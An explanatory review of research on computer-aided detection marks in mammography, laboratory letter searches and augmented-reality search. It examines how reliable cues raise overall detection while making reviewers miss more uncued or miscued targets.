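# Computer-aided cueing and missed uncued targets, from mammography to drone search images

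## How a detector's marks divide targets into cued and uncued

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software points out things in an image that a person might overlook, such as a tumour in a mammogram (a breast X-ray), a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase or a lost walker in a drone photograph. Radiologists have had commercial CAD tools for reading mammograms since 1998.

The detector is software that examines an image and places a mark, usually a box or a circle, wherever a target may be. Mammographers call these marks prompts. The reviewer is the person who inspects the images, such as a film reader, a baggage screener or a member of a search team. Every detector leaves some targets unmarked, so its marks divide targets into cued (marked) and uncued (unmarked).

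Marks help reviewers find cued targets, but can also make them miss more uncued targets than they would without the software. A search team may review its images only once, and the missing person may be in an unmarked frame.

### What a detector does and where it stands

Sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of real targets found. It can be measured for the detector, for the person, or for the two working together, and a good detector does not guarantee that the two will do well together. The detector's sensitivity also depends on the targets. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, analysed a British trial of a tool with a published sensitivity of up to 90%. The tool marked about three quarters of the 60 cancers in the trial.

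High sensitivity comes with false marks. In one study the same tool placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. How much that matters depends on prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. At two marks a case, fewer than one mark in a hundred falls on a cancer in routine screening. The share of marks that fall on a real target is the detector's positive predictive value.

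Two of the three ways to combine a detector with a reviewer differ in when the marks appear. In marks-first review, the marks are visible from the moment the reviewer opens the image and stay visible while the reviewer searches all of it. In marks-after review, the reviewer searches the unmarked image and reaches an answer, then calls up the marks and may revise that answer. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the risks and benefits of these tools, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe marks-after review as the typical procedure in mammography.

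In the third arrangement, flagged-only review, the detector sorts the images, reviewers open only the ones it flags, and nobody looks at the rest. This saves reviewers time, since a single drone search can produce thousands of photographs. The US Food and Drug Administration already treats sorting as a separate job from marking in medical software. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, its guidance document, excludes triage-and-notification software, which has its own device class.

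A target is uncued when the image has no mark or has one only in the wrong place, which is a miscue. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, included both cases in an experiment with volunteers they had trained to spot masses in mammograms. Of every 100 images with a cancer, 60 had the mark on the cancer, 20 had it on other breast tissue and 20 had no mark.

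A miscue and an unmarked image affect a reviewer differently. A bright box draws the eye involuntarily, so after a miscue the reviewer has to dismiss the marked spot and keep searching. An unmarked image reassures the reviewer, and the rarer such images are, the more reassuring they become. In the British trial, the tool left fewer than one in five normal cases unmarked, and Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers therefore learned more from the absence of marks than from their presence.

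This difference is greater when reviewers open only flagged frames. They still open a frame with a miscue and may notice the target beside the box, but they never see a target in an unmarked frame.

### Two stages at which a person misses a target

Even without software, people miss things in images, either because they never look at the spot or because they look at it and decide that it is nothing. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists distinguish the two. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review, describes work by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody, who tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinicians never looked at the nodule, and in the rest they looked at it without recognizing it.

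Kundel and Nodine divided that 70% again by how long the reader looked. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they counted a look of under 600 milliseconds as a failure to recognise the nodule (25% of all misses) and a longer one as a wrong decision about something the reader had noticed (45%). This finer split is less reliable because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues, different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may sort some misses wrongly. The "never looked" category is also approximate, because people see a little to the side of where they point their eyes, and how far depends on the task.

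Looking at a target does not guarantee noticing it, however. In one study that the eye-movement review describes, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, even though their eyes had rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

A mark on a target helps directly with the first stage by drawing the reader's eye to the spot. It also affects the second stage, although the designers of CAD tools did not intend this. Readers in the British trial judged a lesion more suspicious when it was marked, even if they had already considered it unmarked.

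The absence of a mark can lead a reviewer to miss a target at either stage. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways this can happen. A reviewer who sees no mark may cut the search short. A reviewer who has already found something doubtful may dismiss it because the detector did not mark it, which is against the instructions for mammography tools. The third way is the subtlest and breaks no rule. A reviewer who expects marks to appear later may pass over a borderline spot that they would have acted on without the detector, and then no mark appears.

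Because of this last route, marks-after review may not be safe even if reviewers can use marks only to add findings, never to withdraw them. That rule protects only the targets a reviewer reported on the first pass, and expecting marks may have made that pass less careful.

### Automation bias and errors of omission

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, in place of one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or alarm, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. If a reviewer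 overlooks an uncued target with the detector running but would have found it without the detector, that is an omission error.

One of the cleaner demonstrations comes from a simplified flying task rather than an image search. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how 80 students monitored gauges and a map during the task. Half of them had an aid that announced events, and they knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

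The same students did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid reported correctly, which more than made up for the omissions and for the times they followed a wrong instruction. The pattern also appears in professional tasks. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software, although correct advice cut errors by 58.8%.

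Alberdi and Strigini's group resist the common word "complacency" for relaxing on unmarked images, because relying on the absence of a mark is often reasonable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain a target, and that a detector marks 8 of those 10 and leaves 700 of the 990 empty images unmarked. Of the 702 unmarked images, 2 contain a target, or one in 351, compared with one in 100 before the detector ran. A reviewer who relaxes on an unmarked image is responding to real evidence and will be right 700 times out of 702, although the two images that do contain a target may be the ones that matter.

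People miss rare targets more often, even without a detector. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut prevalence from 50% to 1%. In most studies of marks, targets are far more common than in real work. In the British trial, for example, a third of the cases were cancers.

### The arithmetic

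Let d be the share of targets that the detector marks, c the share of cued targets that the reviewer finds, and u the share of uncued targets that the reviewer finds. The sensitivity of the two together is then

S = d × c + (1 − d) × u.

In flagged-only review, u is zero because nobody opens the unflagged images. The formula becomes S = d × c, so S can't exceed d, however careful the reviewer is. Here d must count every target in a flagged frame, since a miscue also gets the frame opened. With the detector in the example above, reviewers would open 298 images instead of 1,000 and could find at most 8 of the 10 targets. They might find a larger share of those 8 than they would in the full set, because targets would appear in about one in 37 images instead of one in 100, and people do better when targets are less rare. This is an inference from the prevalence experiments.

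When people see all the images, the comparison is with the same people working unaided. Write c₀ and u₀ for the shares they find without marks on those same two groups of targets. Marks help overall when

d × (c − c₀) > (1 − d) × (u₀ − u).

The left side is the gain on cued targets and the right side is the loss on uncued ones, each weighted by how common that group is. With d at 0.5, a one-point gain on cued targets offsets a one-point loss on uncued targets. With d at 0.9, it offsets a nine-point loss. So a good detector can raise S while the reviewer becomes much worse at finding the targets it misses, and a study that reports only S will not reveal this. A higher S also does not settle whether the tradeoff is acceptable. The 2009 paper points out that a medical aid with a good average effect may still move risk from one group of patients to another.

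The British trial illustrates the formula. Fifty readers judged the 60 cancers, mixed with 120 normal cases, once with marks and once without.

| | Share of the cancers | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued cancers | 75% | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Uncued cancers | 25% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| All cancers | 100% | 75.3% | 75.8% |

The gain of 1.6 points on cued cancers slightly outweighs the loss of 2.3 points on uncued ones because 75% of the cancers were cued, and the net gain is about half a point. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. There is better evidence that the marks had opposite effects on cued and uncued cancers. When readers changed their answer between the two conditions, the change was more often for the better on cued cancers (147 against 113) and for the worse on uncued ones (89 against 73), and a contrast this large would rarely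 arise by chance (p = 0.027). If the readers had examined only the marked spots and judged every one correctly, they would have found 75% of the cancers, the same share they found without the software.

The column without marks matters most for interpreting other studies. Readers with marks found 88% of cued cancers and 41% of uncued ones, but 43 points of that 47-point gap were there without the marks. Faint or oddly shaped cancers are hard for both software and people to find, so the uncued group is harder to detect from the start. Harm is better measured by u₀ − u, the drop in detection of uncued cancers when readers have marks, than by the gap. Here that drop is about 2 points.

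The same overlap limits the benefit. Readers already found 86% of the cued cancers unaided, so even if they had acted on every correct mark and lost nothing elsewhere, their sensitivity would have risen by only 10.5 points. Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues, in the United States, made a similar calculation for another set of cancers and found a potential gain of about 16 points. Early work of this sort supported the FDA's approval of CAD, and it assumes that c reaches 100% and u does not change. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning detectors towards the targets people tend to miss, even if this doesn't raise the detector's own sensitivity, because a mark on something the reviewer would have found anyway adds nothing to S.

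To measure u₀, somebody has to search the same images without marks. In the trial, each reader saw every case both with and without marks. When reviewers see a set only once, with marks, a low u could mean that the marks misled them or that the targets were hard to find. The same researchers faced this doubt in 2004, when British film readers did unexpectedly badly on a set of mammograms with many uncued cancers.

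## British film readers whose software missed the cancers, 2004

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, set out to estimate how often a film reader misses a cancer that the detector has also missed. The team, software-reliability researchers and a psychologist at City University in London, treated the reader and the detector as two components of one system. To predict how often the system fails, they needed the reader's failure rate on uncued cancers, 1 − u in the notation above.

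### The trial and the gap in its data

They hoped to take that figure from the British trial of 50 readers and 180 cases. Taylor, Champness and colleagues ran it between January 2001 and July 2002 with 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians, and reported it in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005). Two people commonly read each mammogram in British screening, and the trial was partly meant to test whether a radiographer using the software could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

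Readers studied the films on a light box and recorded their findings on a paper printout of the same images. In the sessions with software, the printout also showed the detector's marks. Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the marks, but only their own discipline ensured that they followed this order.

The software had no significant effect on sensitivity or on specificity, the share of normal cases that readers correctly judge to be normal. Taylor and colleagues then gave 35 readers a second set that favoured the software. It contained 44 cancers that film readers had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the detector had marked. Sensitivity rose only from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

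The trial had too few detector failures for the City team's purpose. The detector had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, and it had left just one or two cancers unmarked in each batch of 60 cases. So the team put together a new batch of 60 cases from the manufacturer's stock. Thirty were cancers, and the detector had missed 20 of them, miscuing 11 and leaving nine unmarked.

The researchers wanted readers to take the test set for another batch of the trial, because readers who knew that the detector was failing might change how they used it. They therefore kept the number of cued cancers at 10, close to the 11 to 13 in each trial batch, and raised the total number of cancers only slightly above the trial's maximum of 25. They had also meant to keep the share of unmarked normal cases steady, and they report it as 27%, but by their own count 18 of the 30 normal cases were unmarked, or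 60%. In all, 27 of the 60 cases carried no marks, compared with 7 to 13 in a trial batch.

### The two groups of readers

In Study 1, twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new batch once, with the software's marks. They found 52% of the cancers on average, with individual readers ranging from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers with marks had found 76%. The software may have misled them, or these cancers may have been hard to find with or without it.

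The researchers had not planned a comparison, so they recruited 19 other readers, who read the same 60 cases without marks (Study 2). These readers found 68% of the cancers.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with marks (20 readers) | Correct decisions without marks (19 other readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Miscued cancers | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% |
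| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Normal cases with false marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The differences are statistically significant for unmarked and miscued cancers but not for cued ones. For seven of the nine unmarked cancers, at least 18 of the 20 aided readers failed to recall the case. Two of the nine were recalled by none of the aided readers, while six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one of these and four recalled the other.

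The unaided group's low score suggests that many of the cancers were inherently hard to detect. To find out how hard, the researchers asked six senior members of that group to re-examine all 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. For five of the cancers, at least two of the six readers saw nothing even with a magnifying glass. The researchers concluded that six cancers, four unmarked and two miscued, were probably undetectable by mammography, and repeated the analysis without them. Sensitivity was then 61% with the software's marks and 73% without them. It was 33% and 54% on unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% on miscued ones. All three differences remained significant.

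"Undetectable" may be too strong a word. The percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the four unmarked cancers in this group roughly a third of the time, while aided readers, who saw the same films with no marks on them, recalled them about one time in twenty. Unaided readers recalled unmarked normal cases only 12% of the time, so either some of them saw a trace of these cancers or something else on the film bothered them. The judges rated the breasts as dense and most of the films as technically poor.

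### How much of the drop the marks explain

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. This imbalance probably matters little, since radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly in the trial, and if anything it should favour the aided group.

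The result on cued cancers is a bigger problem. The marks were in the right place and should have helped, yet the aided group did 9 points worse. The gap may be due to chance. But if the aided group were simply less inclined to recall patients, the same 9 points are also part of the 25-point drop on unmarked cancers. Subtracting them leaves 16 points on unmarked cancers and 4 on miscued ones. Excluding the six doubtful cancers, none of which was cued, reduces these to 12 and 3. If the marks did help on cued cancers, the true difference between the groups is larger than 9 points and even less remains.

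Subtracting percentage points also assumes that a difference between groups changes their scores by the same number of points on easy and hard cancers. That may well be wrong, because readers who find 90% of the cued cancers have little room to differ. Comparing odds allows for this. The unaided group's odds of recalling a cued cancer were 9 to 1, and the aided group's were a little over 4 to 1, or roughly half. Applying the same ratio to the unaided group's 46% on unmarked cancers predicts about 29% for the aided group, which scored 21%, a gap of 8 points. Without the six doubtful cancers, the prediction is 36% and the actual score 33%, a gap of 3 points. Measured by odds, a general difference between the groups accounts for most of the drop.

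The aided group recalled fewer patients in every row of the table, whether or not the patients had cancer. This could be because the group had stricter readers or because the software made ordinary readers stricter. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because the two groups each read the cases only once. The unmarked cancers are also a weak basis for a general figure, since only five remain after excluding the four doubtful ones.

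Two further features of the design limit how far the result applies to a clinic. First, half of the cases were cancers, far more than in routine screening. Both groups saw the same cases, so prevalence cannot explain the difference between them, but it may well affect the size of that difference. Second, the aided readers had learned about the detector in the trial, where it marked three quarters of the cancers, and nobody told them it would now mark only a third. Their trust, reasonable in the trial, was too high for the new images. The study therefore measures the effect of a detector getting worse without its users knowing.

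Some of the readers did not notice that the detector was missing two thirds of the cancers in the new batch, up from about a quarter in the trial. Ten of the 20 aided readers returned a questionnaire comparing the two. Eight thought the new batch had the same share of cancers or a smaller one, and eight thought its cases were as easy to read or easier. Four thought the detector had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. The detector had left far more images unmarked, and these five took that for an improvement. Ten replies are weak evidence, but readers who never learn the right answers have little to judge a detector by except how cluttered the images look.

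### Searching less, or taking the absence of marks as reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for why readers missed unmarked cancers. Readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly and never noticed the cancer, or they may have noticed it and dismissed it because it had no mark.

The evidence from these readers favours the second explanation, but only because nobody could observe the first. The study did not record eye movements, and the evidence that marks shorten a search comes from laboratory tasks. To study how readers used the marks, researchers watched them for about a month in all, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that some readers treated the absence of a mark as evidence for not recalling a patient. One reader took a mark on a doubtful area in a dense breast as a reason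 to recall, and said that without it she would probably "let it go".

The trial's normal cases also support this, and here the same readers saw the same images with and without the software. They wrongly recalled 15.5% of the unmarked normal cases for further tests when reading without it, and 9.7% when they could see that the detector had marked nothing. This was the only significant difference between the two conditions when the cases were split by cancer or normal and by whether the detector was right. The absence of marks therefore did change readers' decisions, and in these cases it improved them.

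The trial measured a loss of 2.3 points on uncued cancers, much smaller than the loss in the two-group study. However, most of those cancers were miscued and only a handful had no marks at all, so the trial hardly tested the kind of failure on which the aided group did worst.

The readers were not necessarily wrong to treat an unmarked image as a sign of health. This is often reasonable, as the example of 1,000 images above showed, and research on warning systems suggests that not responding when no alarm sounds can be the cost-effective policy. Even in the new batch, the lack of a mark was some evidence of health, since a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with half of all cases. But it was weaker evidence than in the trial, where one or two of every seven to 13 unmarked cases were cancers.

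The detector's official labelling nevertheless told users not to dismiss a finding just because the device had not marked it. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that people can follow this rule, because experts may come to rely on the marks without realising it. They also doubt that it is the best rule, because it ignores the information that a missing mark provides. A procedure that gave missing marks roughly the right weight would be better, if readers could learn one. They suggest occasionally adding fictitious cases with detector errors to the normal workload, to remind readers that errors happen.

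They also doubt that experience alone will solve the problem. A reader who works with a detector for years learns that it sometimes fails, but also that it is usually right when it marks nothing. Readers most easily learn to recognise the detector's failures on cancers they would have found without it.

### Which readers gained and which lost

The comparison between two groups is hard to interpret, so the trial's own data are a better place to look for harm. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) used those data to examine whether the near-zero average hid gains for some readers and losses for others.

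The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it when working without marks. They measured each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled, again without marks. A reader who recalls patients at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers fitted two models, one for reading with marks and one for reading without, to predict the chance that a reader of given ability would recall a cancer of given difficulty. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the marks.

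The researchers divided the raw data using the resulting map, which showed a gain in one region and a loss in another. With the marks, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six who scored above 0.65 found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). The detector had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones.

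The two effects are closer in number of decisions than in percentages. The gain was about 32 extra correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the loss was about 13 out of 89. The finding about the best readers therefore comes from six people and 13 decisions. Readers' two verdicts on the same cancer differed about one time in seven anyway, and the researchers, who call their method exploratory, drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay.

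Comparing the best readers from one session with themselves in another can also mislead, because some of them were partly lucky in the first session and their scores will tend to fall in the second anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not distort the result, because ability and sensitivity without marks were not significantly correlated across the 50 readers. The p-value was 0.08, so this is only modest reassurance. Taylor and colleagues had also found no evidence in the same data that marks affected able and less able readers differently.

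The missing marks may not be the only cause of the loss, if the loss is real. Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the check separately on cued and uncued cancers and found no significant effect in either group.

### What readers did with individual marks

All of these analyses count recalling a patient with cancer as correct, even if the reader was worried about the wrong spot. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn each area that concerned them and rated how suspicious it was. Their analysis leaves out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled in both conditions, and one whose records were missing.

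In about 13.5% of the recalls of the remaining 45 cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer as suspicious and recalled the patient for something else. There were 196 such recalls both with and without marks. Further tests might still find the cancer in such a patient, or might focus on the wrong place. The researchers warn that a different rule for matching drawings to cancers would change the figure, but a count of recalled patients clearly overstates how many cancers readers saw.

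The 45 mammograms contained 82 features of cancer, such as a mass or a cluster of calcium specks, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them. The table shows how much more or less often the same readers responded to these features with the software than without it.

| Features of cancer | Change in how often readers noted the feature at all | Change in how often they rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
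| Correctly marked (48) | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Unmarked or marked as the wrong kind (34) | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |

The differences in both rows are statistically significant. They are the best evidence in the series that marks made readers worse at finding what the detector missed, because the same people saw the same images and the analysis concerns the cancer itself. The loss is about 4 or 5 points, well below the 25 in the two-group study, although here most of the women's mammograms had a mark somewhere.

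The first column fell by slightly more than the second, which fits a less careful search. If readers had noticed these features but grown less suspicious of them, they could still have recorded them with a low rating, and the first column would have changed less than the second. But readers may not bother to draw something they decide is harmless, so the forms cannot establish why they missed these features.

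Readers also became more suspicious of areas the detector marked. With the software, they were 12.3 points more likely to note a harmless area it had falsely marked and 4.9 points more likely to rate it suspicious, a larger shift than correct marks produced on cancers. Alberdi and colleagues count this as an unintended use, since the marks are only supposed to tell readers where to look. At the conference, a radiologist who regularly used such software disagreed, saying that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for". If he is right that readers should treat a mark as evidence, it is hard to tell them to ignore a missing mark.

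The 2008 analysis also reexamined the best readers, this time scoring them on both sessions together so that one lucky reading would not determine who was selected. The readers with lower scores did better on correctly marked features of moderate difficulty. The top 10 to 20% of readers did worse on some of these features, which missing marks cannot explain. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks mostly distract very able readers, or that after seeing so many false marks, these readers come to treat a mark on a borderline feature as a reason to discount the feature.

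## Laboratory searches for a letter with unreliable marks

The British studies could not show whether film readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly or noticed the cancers but dismissed them. Psychologists have studied this question with a much simpler task, in which volunteers look for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background. The experimenter places every target and mark, and can choose at random which targets to mark. The uncued Ts are then no harder to see than the cued ones, unlike the uncued cancers in the British trial.

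### Where people look when marks are on

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) recorded the eye movements of 47 untrained volunteers during this kind of search. An imitation CAD system drew red circles on some images, sometimes around the T and sometimes around an L. With the circles on, volunteers looked at less of the display. According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a news report on the study, they spent much more time on the circled areas and less time searching elsewhere. When a circle surrounded an L, they were more likely to miss a T in another part of the image.

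Drew told the reporter that the gain on marked targets roughly balanced the loss on unmarked ones. The aid therefore had no net benefit, although the team had designed it to be comparable to a good commercial system. In the notation above, d × (c − c₀) was about equal to (1 − d) × (u₀ − u).

The eye tracking shows that marks change where people look, not only how they judge what they see. This supports the explanation that readers miss an uncued cancer because they never look at it, which the British researchers had no way to observe. But the finding that people search less of the image doesn't rule out the other explanation, that readers look at the cancer and misjudge it.

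A person can look at less of an image without ending the search sooner. Psychologists use "early quitting" to mean ending a search and answering "no target" earlier than one otherwise would. Drew and colleagues did not find the shorter response times that usually go with early quitting, so their volunteers may have spent about the same time on a smaller area. But Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that some of the 2012 images had several marks, which makes the times hard to interpret. They designed a new experiment to measure early quitting, with at most one mark on each image.

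### Marks of two reliabilities

Moher had already shown that a brightly coloured object can make people quit searching sooner and miss more targets, even if it is never the target. The new experiment tested whether this also happens when the object is useful, and whether the effect depends on how often the object correctly marks the target.

Each image contained 12 grey, partly transparent letters, turned at random angles, on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. In a third of the images, one of the letters was a T. Volunteers pressed one key if they saw a T and another if they did not, and had 20 seconds to answer. They did 50 practice images with feedback and then 300 without.

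Most of the volunteers took part online. Of the 176 who finished, the researchers excluded five who did worse than guessing and eight who ran out of time on more than five images, leaving 163. They added the second rule at a reviewer's request, after registering their plan.

The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups, who all saw the same images. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter on every image with a T and on half of the images without one. On images with a T, the circle was around the T 75% of the time for one group (the reliable marks) and 25% of the time for the other (the unreliable marks). All other circles were around an L. Both groups read that the circles would sometimes surround the target, but were not told how often.

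The researchers chose 75% to roughly match published reports of CAD accuracy. Even the reliable circles were wrong more often than right, because half of the empty images also had one. Their positive predictive value was 37.5%, compared with 12.5% for the unreliable circles.

| | No marks | Unreliable marks | Reliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets with the mark on them (d) | none | 25% | 75% |
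| Cued targets found (c) | none to find | 84% | 89% |
| Miscued targets found (u) | none to find | 62% | 42% |
| All targets found, by the formula | | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| All targets found, as measured | 63% | 67% | 78% |

For the reliable marks, the formula gives S = 0.75 × 89% + 0.25 × 42%, or 77.3%. For the unreliable marks, it gives 0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 62%, or 67.5%. Both results are within one percentage point of the measured hit rates, and rounding in the published figures could explain the difference.

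Volunteers with reliable marks had a hit rate on cued targets 26 points higher than people without marks. Cued targets were three quarters of the total, so this added 19.5 points to S. Their hit rate on miscued targets was 21 points lower, which took away about 5. The unreliable marks helped almost as much on each target they cued, but they cued few targets, and the overall hit rate of 67% did not differ significantly from the 63% without marks. The hit rate on miscued targets fell by one point, well within chance.

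The better detector therefore raised the total found the most, but it also did the most to reduce people's chances of finding the targets it missed. People with reliable marks were only two thirds as likely to find a miscued T as people with no marks. They missed about 23 of every 100 targets, compared with 37 for the unaided group. Nearly two thirds of those 23 were miscued, although only a quarter of all targets were.

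This is a cleaner measure of harm than the British researchers could get. The marks missed targets at random, so u₀ is the unaided group's 63% and the whole 21-point drop counts as a loss. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that differences between the groups caused the drop, whereas they may have caused some of it in the 2004 study.

Volunteers with reliable marks still missed 11% of the circled Ts, probably after looking at many of them. Moher and colleagues suggest that some Ts were very hard to tell from Ls, and that some volunteers pressed the wrong key or were not paying close attention. Volunteers with either kind of mark reported a T on only 4 to 6% of the empty images, and the rate of these false reports did not differ significantly among the three groups.

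### When a detector gets worse unnoticed

The volunteers with unreliable marks protected themselves by continuing to search, which they could do because they had some idea of how good the marks were. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked how often a circle surrounded a target. The group with reliable marks said 31.8% on average (the right answer was 37.5%), and the group with unreliable marks said 23.2% (the right answer was 12.5%). The two groups' estimates differed in the right direction, but by less than the true rates did.

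The film readers in 2004 were in a worse position because their detector got worse without their knowing. The letter experiment allows a rough estimate of how much such a change might reduce detection. Suppose people keep the habits they formed with reliable marks and still find 89% of cued targets and 42% of miscued ones, but the marks now fall on only a third of the targets, as in the 2004 batch. S is then about 58%, 5 points below what people achieved with no marks. With those habits, people do worse with marks than without them once d falls below about 45%.

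Nobody has run this version of the experiment. Volunteers might well adapt after a few dozen images, but they would have to notice the change first.

### Response times and early quitting

The best evidence on early quitting comes from the images without a T. They contain no target that would end the search, so the response time measures how long a person is willing to keep looking. The table gives the average time each group took to answer correctly that there was no T. The unaided group saw no marks, but the researchers could still split its times by whether the image had a circle for the other groups.

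| Images without a T | No marks | Unreliable marks | Reliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a circle for the marked groups | 4.45 s | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Images with no circle for any group | 4.38 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

On images with a circle, people with reliable marks gave up about 1.2 seconds sooner than the unaided group, roughly a quarter of the search time. Unreliable marks made no significant difference. But the group with reliable marks was also more than 0.8 seconds faster on images with no circle. Within that group, a circle shortened the search by only a further quarter of a second, a small effect but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001).

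The times support early quitting, but most of it came from people with a good aid searching less in general, and the circle explains a smaller part. In a real search, this would mean that a good detector makes reviewers less thorough even on images where it has marked nothing.

That last step is shaky because, in the marked groups, an image without a circle never contained a T, so anyone who worked this out could answer at once. Moher and colleagues think that the volunteers did not work it out. Asked how often an image without a circle contained a target, the group with reliable marks said 17.8% on average, when the correct answer was zero. That group was also no more accurate on these images than the unaided group. The researchers also argue that volunteers who knew the pattern would have answered faster on images without a circle, and that this did not happen. But the table shows that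 the group with reliable marks did answer faster on them. Some volunteers may have sensed that unmarked images were usually empty, without being sure of it.

The volunteers also had some reason to give up early. Of the 300 images, those with reliable marks saw about 125 on which the circle was around an L, and about 25 of these had a T somewhere else. Once they had ruled out the circled letter, the chance that the image contained a T was 20%, down from one in three at the start. With unreliable marks it was 75 images out of 175, or 43%, so it made sense to search harder. When the researchers asked for this probability, the average answers were 23% and 37%, which is not far off. (The paper gives 12.5% and 37.5% as the right answers, but those are shares of all the images with a circle, including the ones where it was around the T.)

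Moher and colleagues accept that this may explain the difference between the groups. They add that the only drawback of searching the rest of the image would have been the extra time, and that the group with unreliable marks showed that people can do it. When the target is a cancer or a missing person, a 20% chance would be more than enough reason to keep looking.

The researchers expected people who found a miscued T to take longer, because they would begin with the wrong letter. Volunteers with a circle did take slightly longer (3.4 and 3.6 seconds, against 3.3 without marks), but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that a circle may get people to start searching sooner, which would make up for the time spent on the wrong letter. Early quitting could also hide the delay, because the times include only correct answers. If people give up before they reach the hardest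 Ts, they miss letters that would have taken a long time to find, and those long times are left out of the average.

### What a letter search leaves out

In the marked groups, every image with a T had a circle somewhere on it, so the experiment tested only miscues. It can't show how often people overlook a target in an image with no mark, which was where the aided film readers in 2004 did worst.

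Targets were also much more common than in a real search. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell and Kunar (2012) in which most of the data came from sessions with a target on only 2% of images. There, people answered faster when an image had no mark than when it had a mark in the wrong place. People with reliable marks did the opposite in the letter experiment. Moher and colleagues think that people learn how likely a target is after each kind of mark and adjust their search to match. If so, the size of the effect will vary from one setting to another. Russell and Kunar did find similar effects of marks when targets were common, but they usually collected those data after the rare-target sessions, so habits from those sessions may have carried over.

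Volunteers who search for letters online have little at stake, and professionals may be more careful. But a real detector's errors are not random, so a reviewer who stops searching early may do so on the images that most need a long search.

### Wrong cues in an augmented-reality headset

The pull of a reliable mark also appears in searches for physical objects in a room. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 students look for one toy-block model among 48 on the floor, tables and shelves. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the model for five seconds. They wore an augmented-reality headset, which displays graphics over the wearer's view. In some searches, the headset showed a green arrow that pointed to the model. In others, it showed the model's position on a small map or kept an icon of the model in view.

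Half of the students got cues that were always right. The other half got wrong cues on 17% of the searches, and their instructions warned them that they could not fully rely on the cues. Without any cue, students chose correctly about 65% of the time. In the group with some wrong cues, students with the arrow chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong.

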